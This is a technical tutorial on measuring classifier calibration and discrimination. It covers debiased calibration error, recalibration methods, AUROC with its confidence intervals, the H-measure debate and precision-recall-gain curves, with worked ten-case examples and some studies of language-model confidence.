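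Small samples inflate ECE in current work on AI models. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a multilingual model's confidence on Portuguese requests had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. The analysis used 15 bins and included categories with as few as 30 requests. With 30 requests and evenly spread scores, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.2. For the models without fine-tuning, the median category's ECE in Portuguese was about three times the overall figure. A perfectly calibrated model would show a similar ratio if its test set were split into ten equal groups, because its ECE shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, and √10 is about 3.2. Some of the categories may well be miscalibrated, but these figures alone cannot show it.

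### Removing the bias

Meteorologists found a way to subtract the part of the error that chance produces, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. It works with squared gaps, like the reliability term of the Brier score:

E² = Σ (n_b / N) · [(r_b − o_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)].

The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the observed share. For a bin with a mean score of 0.3 and 5 positives among 10 cases, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.25/9 = 0.028, which leaves 0.012. With 500 positives among 1,000 cases, the correction is 0.00025 and nearly all of the squared gap remains. Kumar and colleagues show that, with the correction, the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins itself. The corrected total can fall below zero when the gaps are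 smaller than expected by chance, and the natural estimate of the error is then zero.

The correction still requires choosing how many bins to use. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number grows with the sample size, and proposed using the largest number of bins for which the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. Petersen and colleagues combined this rule with the correction and added a minimum of 10 cases per bin. The square root of E² is their debiased root mean squared calibration error.

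Petersen and colleagues tested it on simulated data with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version the true risk equalled the score R, so the model was perfectly calibrated. In the other the true risk was R², so every score between 0 and 1 was too high. The correct ECE is 0 in the first version and 1/6 (about 0.17) in the second. The correct root mean squared errors are 0 and 0.18. They repeated each experiment 100 times at several sample sizes.

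The usual estimates with 15 bins were strongly biased, especially for the well-calibrated model and small samples. Chance can only make a true calibration gap of zero look larger, but it makes a large gap look smaller about as often as larger. The correction and the flexible number of bins each improved the estimates, and using both worked best.

The simulation may somewhat overstate how well the new measure works, because in both versions the true frequency rises steadily with the score, as the rule for choosing bins assumes. Removing the bias leaves the random error, so an estimate for a small group still needs a confidence interval.

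### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score r with a corrected score g(r), where g is a function fitted to past scores and outcomes. The evaluator should fit g on one set of cases and check calibration on another, because even a useless correction can look good on the cases used to fit it. For example, a logistic correction always gives a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on those cases.

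Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, applies the calibration regression from above:

logit g(r) = a + ζ·logit(r).

With a = 0 and ζ = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 because its odds fall from 9 to 3, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The method has only two parameters, so it needs few cases, but it can correct only errors of this shape.

Beta calibration has three parameters:

logit g(r) = c + a·ln(r) − b·ln(1 − r).

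The formula follows from assuming that the scores of positive and negative cases each have a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If a equals b, the formula reduces to logistic recalibration. If they differ, the correction can be stronger at one end of the range than at the other. The simulated model with a true risk of R² needs such a correction. Its true logit is 2·ln(r) − ln(1 − r) − ln(1 + r), which beta calibration with a = 2 and b = 1 matches closely because the last term varies only between 0 and 0.69.

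Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It goes through the cases in order of score and merges neighbouring cases into a block wherever the observed frequency would fall. Every case in a block gets the block's share of positives as its risk. In the ten-case test set, the three lowest scores become 0, the scores from 0.3 to 0.5 become 1/3, 0.6 and 0.7 become 1/2, and the two highest become 1. Ten cases are too few to justify risks of exactly 0 and 1, which illustrates why the method needs a lot of data. Petersen and colleagues used isotonic regression for the depression model, which had about 80,000 cases available for recalibration, and beta calibration for a reoffending model, which had about 465.

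### What recalibration does to the ranking

A strictly increasing g preserves the order of the scores, including ties, so it doesn't change AUROC. For example, squaring the ten scores leaves AUROC the same but lowers their mean from 0.455 to 0.285 and raises the O:E ratio from 0.88 to 1.40, so the scores are now too low on average. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope and beta calibration with positive a and b are also strictly increasing.

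Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. Before recalibration, the ten-case set has 24 pairs of a positive and a negative case, and the positive case has the higher score in 20 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Isotonic regression keeps those 20 pairs in the right order and turns three of the four wrongly ordered pairs into ties. In the fourth, the positive case at 0.3 still ranks below the negative case at 0.7. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC rises to 21.5/24, or 0.90.

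This rise in AUROC comes from fitting and testing on the same cases, since isotonic regression merges scores exactly where the ranking was wrong in the fitting data. On new cases, the original order within a merged block may have been informative, in which case the ties lower AUROC.

Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, can also change the ranking. It divides the logits of all answer options by the same number, the temperature. With two options, this is logistic recalibration without an intercept. With more options, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose a language model assigns its top answer a probability of 0.65 on one question, with the rest split evenly among three other options, and 0.60 on another question, with the rest on one other option. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 0.44 and 0.55, which reverses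 their order.

### Recalibrating the confidence of language models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked language models to rate their confidence in their own answers on a ten-step verbal scale. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, isotonic regression fitted on separate questions cut the ECE of these ratings from 0.266 to 0.001. The AUROC was only 0.546, so the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report that recalibration left the AUROC unchanged, which is exactly true only if the regression merged no steps of the scale. The ECE of 0.001 is also partly luck, because with 1,000 questions the share of correct answers alone has a standard deviation of about 0.015.

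In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) measured the probability that seven language models assigned to their answers on a multiple-choice test in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Platt scaling, fitted for each model and language on half the data, reduced the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 on the other half. If Grimbly calculated the ECE separately for each language, with about 1,000 answers in 15 bins, chance alone would account for most of the remaining error.

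Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The share was about 7.5% in the African languages, both before and after recalibration. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. Recalibration made the probabilities believable, but a company that passed doubtful answers to a person could not have let the model answer more questions at that error rate.

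Two confidence measures can have similar ECEs without being equally useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three measures and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, a difference well within what chance could produce, but the agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. The pooled comparison used different questions for each measure, which may explain part of the difference in resolution.

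### Correcting for a changed base rate

Evaluators sometimes know in advance why a model's scores will be wrong. Developers often train models on balanced data, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, even when the outcome is rare. This makes the scores too high for the population, but there is a simple correction.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a positive outcome for a case with features X are

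P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X) = π/(1 − π) × P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0).

If positive cases look the same in the training data and the population, and negative cases do too, the last ratio is the same in both. Only the base rate changes, from π₀ in training to π₁ in the population, so

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

For balanced training data, π₀/(1 − π₀) is 1. If the population's base rate is 5%, π₁/(1 − π₁) is 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. The correction changes the odds for a score of 0.5 from 1 to 1/19, which is a risk of 0.05. It changes the odds for a score of 0.9 from 9 to 9/19, which is a risk of 0.32. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts ln 19 = 2.94 from every score, so it leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged.

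Petersen and colleagues, for example, selected equal numbers of people with and without a diagnosis for their depression model, so the good calibration they report applies to that balanced sample. In a population where 2% of people received a diagnosis each year, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of 2%.

The correction is wrong if the base rate changed for another reason. Suppose that half of the 60-year-olds in a second population smoke, instead of a fifth, and that the risks are still 18% for smokers and 8% for non-smokers. The base rate rises from 10% to 13%, but a model that gives smokers 0.18 and non-smokers 0.08 is still perfectly calibrated. The correction would wrongly raise the smokers' score to 0.23. Before using the formula, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the mix of features changed or only the proportion of positive and negative cases. The safest way to check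 is to use a small sample of outcomes from the new population.

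## Computing and reading AUROC

Recalibration changes a model's scores but mostly preserves their order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, measures how good that order is. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

### Drawing the curve

The curve for the ten-case test set starts at a threshold above 0.9, where the model flags nobody. The threshold then drops past one case at a time. There are four positive cases and six negative ones, so each positive case moves the curve up by 1/4 and each negative case moves it right by 1/6.

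| Score of newly flagged case | Outcome | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | + | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | + | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | − | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | + | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | − | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | − | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | + | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | − | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.05 | − | 1 | 1 |

Every ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect model's curve goes straight up to the top left corner and then across.

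The area consists of six columns, one for each step to the right. Each is 1/6 wide and as high as the true positive rate at that step. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.833.

### Why the area is a probability

Each column represents one negative case, and its height is the share of positive cases that score higher than that negative case. The average height is therefore the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher.

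Counting the pairs directly gives the same result. The positive cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all six negative cases, the one at 0.6 outranks five, and the one at 0.3 outranks three. That makes 20 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.833.

To count each tie as half a pair, Newcombe (2006), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic*, writes the quantity as

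Pr(Y > X) + ½ Pr(Y = X),

where Y is the score of a random positive case and X that of a random negative one. If the negative case at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, it would have tied with a positive case, and AUROC would have been 20.5/24, or 0.854. On the plot, a tie turns the step to the right and the step up into one diagonal line, and the triangle under the diagonal supplies the extra half pair.

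The number of correctly ordered pairs is also the Mann-Whitney statistic U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. For large test sets, calculating U from ranks is quicker than counting pairs. With all cases ranked from lowest score to highest, U is the sum of the ranks of the m positive cases minus m(m + 1)/2, the smallest possible sum. Here the positive cases have ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, so U = 30 − 10 = 20.

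In the data on 26,901 women, a model that used only age had an AUROC of 0.70, which means that in 70% of pairs of one woman who developed cardiovascular disease and one who did not, the woman who developed it was older. An AUROC of 0.833 does not mean that the model classifies 83% of cases correctly, or that a person with a high score has an 83% chance of the outcome. Cook warns against both readings.

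AUROC also ignores how far apart the two scores in a pair are. Cook points out that separating a risk of 1.0% from one of 1.1% can raise AUROC as much as separating 5% from 20%, although only the second difference is likely to affect treatment. A risk factor that triples the odds of disease between people two standard deviations apart has an AUROC of only 0.65 on its own, but tripling a risk of 8% makes it 24%, which can be a reason to start treatment.

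### What makes AUROC convenient

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, so two evaluators with the same scores and outcomes will get the same figure. Its chance level is also fixed at 0.5, whatever the base rate. A model that flags people at random with probability p has true and false positive rates that are both p on average, so random scores give a curve along the diagonal.

Adding or removing positive or negative cases at random does not change AUROC either, apart from sampling error. If the test set contained ten copies of each negative case, the base rate would fall from 40% to 6%, but 200 of 240 pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would still be 0.833. In practice, populations with different base rates usually also differ in case mix, which does affect AUROC.

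A user can also reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds on the plot by choosing between them at random, as Flach and Kull explain in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. In the ten-case set, a threshold of 0.55 gives a false positive rate of 1/6 and a true positive rate of 0.75, and a threshold of 0.25 gives 1/2 and 1. Choosing between them by coin toss gives 1/3 and 0.875 on average. This is better than the threshold of 0.45, which has the same false positive rate but a true positive rate of only 0.75.

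Connecting the best points this way produces the curve's convex hull. Its area here is 0.896, the same as the AUROC after isotonic regression, because the two methods merge the same cases. The slope of each segment is the increase in the true positive rate divided by the increase in the false positive rate. Multiplying the slope by the base-rate odds gives the calibrated odds. For example, the slope is 1.5 between false positive rates of 0 and 1/6. The base-rate odds are 2/3, so the calibrated odds are 1, equivalent to the risk of 1/2 that isotonic regression gave the cases at 0.6 and 0.7.

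### AUROC and expected accuracy

AUROC also has a linear relation to classification accuracy. Flach and Kull give it as

E[accuracy] = π(1 − π)(2·AUROC − 1) + ½.

The expected accuracy is an average over all shares of cases that the user might flag, from none to all, with every share equally likely. For the ten cases, it is 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.5 = 0.66. Averaging the accuracy over the eleven points of the curve, with half weight for each of the two end points, gives the same number.

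The assumption about thresholds matters a great deal when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 1%, even a perfect ranking has an expected accuracy of only 51%, because a user who picks the share of people to flag at random usually flags far too many. Flagging nobody would be 99% accurate. The identity is correct, but few users choose thresholds this way.

### Confidence intervals

The AUROC of a test set is an estimate, and its error depends separately on the numbers of positive and negative cases. A test set with ten positive cases and 10,000 negative ones gives a poor estimate because ten cases are too few to show much about how positive cases score.

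DeLong's method is the usual way to calculate a confidence interval. For each positive case, find the share of negative cases it outranks. In the ten-case set these shares are 1, 1, 5/6 and 1/2, with a variance of 0.056. For each negative case, find the share of positive cases that outrank it, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.042. The variance of AUROC is then

0.056/4 + 0.042/6 = 0.021,

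and its square root, the standard error, is 0.144. The 95% interval is 0.833 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or 0.55 to 1.12.

An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the method has failed here. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, measured how often intervals of this kind contain the true value. With 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 89% of the time. Calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting it back worked much better and keeps both limits between 0 and 1. For the ten cases, it gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.97.

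Neither DeLong's interval nor its logit version works when every positive case outranks every negative one. All the shares are then 1 and their variance is 0, so DeLong's interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model were certain to be perfect. The logit version cannot be calculated because the logit of 1 is infinite.

For groups of 50 cases or fewer, and whenever the separation is perfect, Sutariya and Petersen therefore use a method by Newcombe, which R Documentation's *wmwTest* describes as a modification of an older interval by Hanley and McNeil. It considers each possible true value A and estimates how much the observed AUROC would vary if A were correct:

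Var(A) = A(1 − A)/(mn) × [1 + k(1 − A)/(2 − A) + kA/(1 + A)],

where m and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases and k = (m + n)/2 − 1. The interval contains every A that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed AUROC. For the ten-case set, that is 0.45 to 0.96. If the same four positive cases had outranked all six negative ones, the interval would have been 0.63 to 1, which is a reasonable summary of how little ten cases can prove.

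The bootstrap is more general. The evaluator calculates AUROC for each of perhaps 1,000 resampled test sets and takes the middle 95% of the results. Van Calster and colleagues did this for the ovarian tumour model and found an interval of 0.89 to 0.93 around an AUROC of 0.91. In small groups, some resampled sets may contain no positive cases. With 2 positive cases among 20, this happens 12% of the time. Sutariya and Petersen avoid the problem by resampling positive and negative cases separately. The bootstrap doesn't help when the model separates positive and negative cases perfectly, because every resampled set will be perfectly separated too.

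Readers of a published study may know only the AUROC and the total number of cases N. Kottas and colleagues offer a formula for this situation:

AUROC ± 1.96 × √(AUROC(1 − AUROC)/(0.75N − 1)).

For an AUROC of 0.80 and 200 cases, the method gives a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.86. It assumes about as many positive as negative cases. When one class was nine times as large as the other, the interval typically contained the true value only 76% of the time.

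An evaluator comparing two models on the same test set should calculate a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. Both AUROCs depend on the same cases, so their errors tend to be correlated, which DeLong's method accounts for. According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's method assumes that both models are already trained and that the test cases are independent of the training data. The interval therefore doesn't include the uncertainty from retraining the models on other data.

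### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

Suppose a threshold has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Even if the rest of the curve were straight lines from this point to the two corners, AUROC would be 0.925. The table shows the results when 100,000 people take the test.

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
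| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

AUROC is the same in both populations, but in the second, 98 of every 100 alarms are false. For at least half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate must be at least 999 times the false positive rate. Because the true positive rate cannot exceed 1, the false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.001. That part of the plot contributes at most about 0.001 to AUROC, so nearly all of the area comes from thresholds at which most alarms are false.

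Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless reject the claim that AUROC is misleading for rare outcomes. They argue that AUROC is meant to measure discrimination, and that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, whether the outcome is rare or common. They are right about this, but it is still a mistake to infer high precision from a high AUROC, because precision also depends on the base rate and the threshold.

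The same problem can arise with a common outcome. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, tested a model that predicts whether men treated for testicular cancer still have tumour tissue that surgeons should remove. The base rate was 67% and AUROC was 0.77. At a risk threshold of 20%, which earlier work had suggested for surgery, the model flagged 99% of the men with remaining tumour and 93% of the men without, so using it was almost the same as operating on everyone.

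Adding two blood markers raised AUROC by 0.03 (interval −0.01 to 0.08). But at the 20% threshold, the larger model correctly classified about 9% more of the men without tumour (interval 4% to 14%). A standard ROC curve would not have shown either result, because its points aren't labelled with thresholds. Verbakel and colleagues reviewed 86 validation studies and found that 52 printed a curve without thresholds and only one printed a curve with several. They recommend reporting the true and false positive rates at the thresholds that matter.

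### Curves that cross, and partial areas

Two models can have the same AUROC but be good at different things. Suppose models C and D score the same 100 people, 50 of whom are positive.

- Model C gives 25 of the positive cases a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 1/3.
- Model D gives 25 of the negative cases a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 2/3.

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Both also have an AUROC of 0.75, because each ranks half the pairs correctly and ties the other half. Their curves cross at a false positive rate of 1/3. If the user breaks ties at random, C finds 55% of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 0.1, and D finds 20%. At a false positive rate of 0.5, C finds 75% and D finds all of them. C is therefore better for choosing whom to send for an expensive procedure, and D is better for deciding who can safely go home.

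The usual remedy is a partial AUROC, the area under only the relevant part of the curve. For false positive rates from 0 to 0.1, the partial area is 0.0525 for C and 0.01 for D, out of a possible 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives the average true positive rate in that range, 0.525 for C and 0.10 for D.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against partial areas because the limits are hard to justify. If a true positive rate of at least 90% is required, the risk threshold this implies can vary widely between models and populations. A limit on the false positive rate has the same weakness. As the table above shows, at a false positive rate of 0.05, most alarms can be correct or hardly any. If the user knows roughly which risk thresholds are reasonable, comparing net benefit at those thresholds is more direct.

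### Hand's objection

Hand (2009) makes a more fundamental objection in *Measuring classifier performance*, that comparing models by AUROC amounts to using different misclassification costs for each model. Delong and Wüthrich build on this objection.

Let a false positive cost t and a missed positive case cost 1 − t. The best threshold for a calibrated score is then t. If the user doesn't yet know the costs, an evaluator can calculate the lowest possible loss for each value of t and average over the values that seem plausible. Hand proves that AUROC corresponds to an average of this kind:

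average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

But this average weights each t by the share of cases to which the model, once calibrated, gives the score t. Model C gives 75 of its 100 cases a score of 1/3, so t = 1/3 gets 75% of the weight for C, while t = 2/3 gets 75% for D.

| Model | Loss per case at t = 1/3 | Loss per case at t = 2/3 | Value of t with 75% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1/3 |
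| D | 0.083 | 0.167 | 2/3 |

The remaining weight falls on t = 1 for C and t = 0 for D, where the loss is 0. Both averages are therefore 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.125, which matches the formula. AUROC rates C as if missing a positive case were twice as bad as a false alarm, and D as if a false alarm were twice as bad as missing a positive case. It gives the models equal scores, although anyone who applied either weighting to both would clearly prefer one model. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

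Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every model. It is

H = 1 − L/L_max,

where L is the model's average loss and L_max is the average loss of a model with no discrimination. H is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Hand's default weights, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, are highest at t = 0.5 and fall to zero at 0 and 1. With these weights, C and D both have an H of 0.35. If missing a positive case is worse, the user can choose weights that peak at t = 1/4, using a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4. H is then 0.23 for C and 0.45 for D.

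Using real data, Hand compared two models for predicting whether bank customers would be good or bad risks. One had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the other had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035, so the two measures rank the models differently. The example proves that this can happen with real data. But both models are close to useless, the data set was small, and Hand gives no confidence intervals, so the example is weak evidence of how often the choice of measure matters.

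The default weights later changed to a distribution that peaks at the base rate, which *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed mainly for data with very few positive cases. The new weights are still broad. At a base rate of 1%, about half the weight falls on thresholds above 0.3, which would be strange choices for most rare diseases.

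### The reply, and what remains of each side

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on another. They instead suppose that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all values of t are equally likely, and losses are doubled to put them on the same scale as the error rate, then

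expected loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

A higher AUROC now means a lower expected loss, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model. The drawback is that users often choose bad thresholds, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 when there are equal numbers of positive and negative cases, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept that this derivation is correct. They still object that it assumes every rank is equally likely to be the threshold, which would make a user as likely to flag almost everyone as almost no one. Their example is Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million, so nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population.

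Some users do choose a rank instead of a risk. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, discuss fraud teams and screening programmes that can investigate only a fixed share of cases. They agree that AUROC treats models consistently in these settings, but a team that can investigate only 2% or 3% of cases has no reason to care how well a model performs when it flags 80%.

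Both sides accept that AUROC is a sound measure of ranking. Hand's objection holds when people set thresholds according to costs, as doctors do when they operate on patients whose risk of cancer is above 10%. A higher AUROC then guarantees better decisions only if one model's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere. The reply shows that AUROC can also be a consistent measure of decisions, but only for users who choose thresholds in a way that few would defend.

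The H-measure also has weaknesses. Flach and colleagues show that it is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest loss against the costs. They see no stronger reason for Hand's default weights than for equal ones, and Hand also calls the choice arbitrary. H is most useful when the evaluator can say which costs are plausible, but the evaluator can then also report net benefit over the same range of costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) conclude more generally that evaluators should establish how users will choose the threshold before picking a measure to match.

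## Computing and reading the area under the precision-recall-gain curve

AUROC cannot show what share of alarms are false, so people who have to follow up every alarm often use a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Neither precision nor recall uses the number of true negatives. This suits tasks such as web search, where, as Flach and Kull point out, most pages are irrelevant to most queries and correctly leaving out one more adds nothing.

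Flach and Kull found several faults in the precision-recall curve and proposed a rescaled version, the precision-recall-gain curve. The area under this curve, AUPRG, corrects some of these faults but has other problems when positive cases are rare.

### The ordinary precision-recall curve and its faults

The ten-case test set has four positive cases, so recall rises by 0.25 with each one. Precision at the four thresholds where recall rises is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7. Their mean, 0.830, is the average precision, a popular estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

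The precision-recall curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, because the lowest threshold flags everyone. Precision is undefined (0/0) when nobody is flagged, so the curve's starting point has to be defined as a limit. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that this limit is the probability that a case with an extremely high score is positive. It can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the base rate and how the highest scores are distributed.

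On a given test set, the precision-recall curve and the ROC curve contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that one model's ROC curve is nowhere below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is nowhere below the other's. The faults of the precision-recall curve concern how people read and summarise it.

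One fault of AUPR is that its chance level changes with the base rate, π. Random scores have a precision of π at every recall, so an AUPR of 0.4 is no better than chance at a base rate of 0.4 but impressive at a base rate of 0.01. If the ten-case set contained ten copies of each negative case, AUROC would stay at 0.833, but average precision would fall from 0.830 to 0.587. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) shows that this change can be predicted from the formula for precision. In a simulated example, the predicted curve closely matched the one observed after nine tenths of the positive cases were removed.

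The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate, π. The worst ranking places every negative case before every positive one, which gives a precision of πt/(πt + 1 − π) at recall t. No precision-recall curve can fall below this one. In a large test set, the area under it is 0.23 at a base rate of 0.4 and 0.005 at a base rate of 0.01.

Interpolation is another difficulty. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives results that lie on a straight line in an ROC plot but on a curve in a precision-recall plot. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One threshold finds 5 true positives with 5 false positives, for a precision of 0.50, and another finds 10 with 30, for a precision of 0.25. Choosing between them by coin toss gives 7.5 true positives and 17.5 false positives on average, for a precision of 0.30, whereas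 a straight line between the two points would give 0.375. The error can be very large when the points are far apart. For a curve with a single known point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1, drawing straight lines to the ends gave an area of 0.50, while the correct area was 0.031.

Flach and Kull's deepest objection to AUPR is that it is an arithmetic mean of precisions. Suppose one threshold gives 10 true positives and no false positives, and another gives 10 true positives and 30 false positives. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, and their arithmetic mean is 0.625. But using each threshold once gives 20 true positives among 50 alarms, a precision of 0.40. This is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/1 and 1/0.25. Flach and Kull's conclusion that any arithmetic average of precisions is wrong goes a little too far, because if two models each flag 20 cases, the arithmetic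 mean of their precisions is exactly the precision of the 40 alarms together. This exception doesn't apply to different thresholds on one model, which never flag the same number of cases.

### One classifier, six areas

Software makes these problems worse because programs connect the points of the curve differently. For the ten cases, average precision gives 0.830, straight lines give 0.811, and the correct curved interpolation gives 0.812. The differences are larger when many cases share a score.

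Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten programs on a classifier that sorted blood cells into CD4⁺ T cells and all others. The programs returned six different values of AUPR, from 0.416 to 0.684. This was an extreme case, because the classifier gave only two distinct scores to more than 800,000 cells, so nearly all of the curve was interpolated. But the choice of program also changed the results of a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, in which one of the 13 teams came first by some calculations and last by others. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC.

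Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining points with straight lines generally gave the highest. Chen and colleagues advise against using straight lines and recommend that researchers name the program, its version and its method. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) had earlier compared eight estimators and also favoured average precision, along with two others.

### F1 and F-beta

To judge a single threshold, researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

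F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The second form shows that F1 treats a false alarm and a missed positive case as equally bad. F-beta allows them to differ:

Fβ = (1 + β²)·TP / ((1 + β²)·TP + FP + β²·FN).

In F-beta, a missed positive case counts β² times as much as a false alarm. F-beta equals precision when β is 0 and approaches recall as β grows. The best threshold for the ten cases therefore depends on β.

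| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

F-beta depends on the base rate because precision does. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, examined what this means for rankings of models. At a fixed base rate, their result amounts to ranking models by

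TPR / (FPR + β²·π/(1 − π)).

As the base rate approaches 0, the last term vanishes, and the ranking of models depends only on TPR/FPR, as it does for precision. At a base rate of 1%, the term for F1 is 0.01, so F1 ranks models with false positive rates well above 1% almost entirely by precision, although it is supposed to balance precision and recall.

Piérard and colleagues propose choosing the β whose F_β score ranks the models halfway between their ranking by precision and their ranking by recall. They measure the distance between two rankings by the number of swaps of neighbouring models needed to turn one into the other. For the 16 entries in a medical imaging contest, that β was 0.43, and any β above about 1.5 gave the same ranking as recall alone. But the halfway point depends on which models are entered. If the user knows how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed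 case, that number is a better basis for β.

### Precision gain and recall gain

Flach and Kull start from the policy of flagging everyone, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Flagging people at random with any lower probability gives a lower F1. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.57 at a base rate of 0.4, and 0.67 at a base rate of 0.5, which many readers would consider a respectable result.

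A model with a precision or a recall below π cannot match that F1. The highest-scoring case in the ten-case set illustrates this. Flagging it alone gives a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. Flach and Kull therefore treat π as the lowest value of interest for both precision and recall, and rescale each so that π becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. Because precision and recall are ratios, they rescale the reciprocals:

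gain(x) = (1/x − 1/π) / (1 − 1/π) = (x − π) / ((1 − π)·x).

The reciprocal of precision is (TP + FP)/TP, or 1 + FP/TP, and the reciprocal of recall is 1 + FN/TP. Substituting these gives

precision gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × FP/TP

recall gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × FN/TP.

For the ten cases, π/(1 − π) is 2/3. A threshold of 0.55 gives 3 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative, so precision gain and recall gain are both 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.78. Precision and recall are both 0.75, and rescaling them linearly from the range [0.4, 1] to [0, 1] would give 0.58.

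The argument for starting at a recall of π holds only for Fβ scores with β of at least 1. For someone who cares mainly about precision, lower recalls can be worthwhile. At a base rate of 0.1, a model with perfect precision beats flagging everyone on F0.5 once its recall exceeds 0.027, but recall gain is negative until recall reaches 0.1.

### Computing AUPRG for the ten cases

The precision-recall-gain curve has recall gain on the horizontal axis and precision gain on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls past each case, the counts and gains change as follows.

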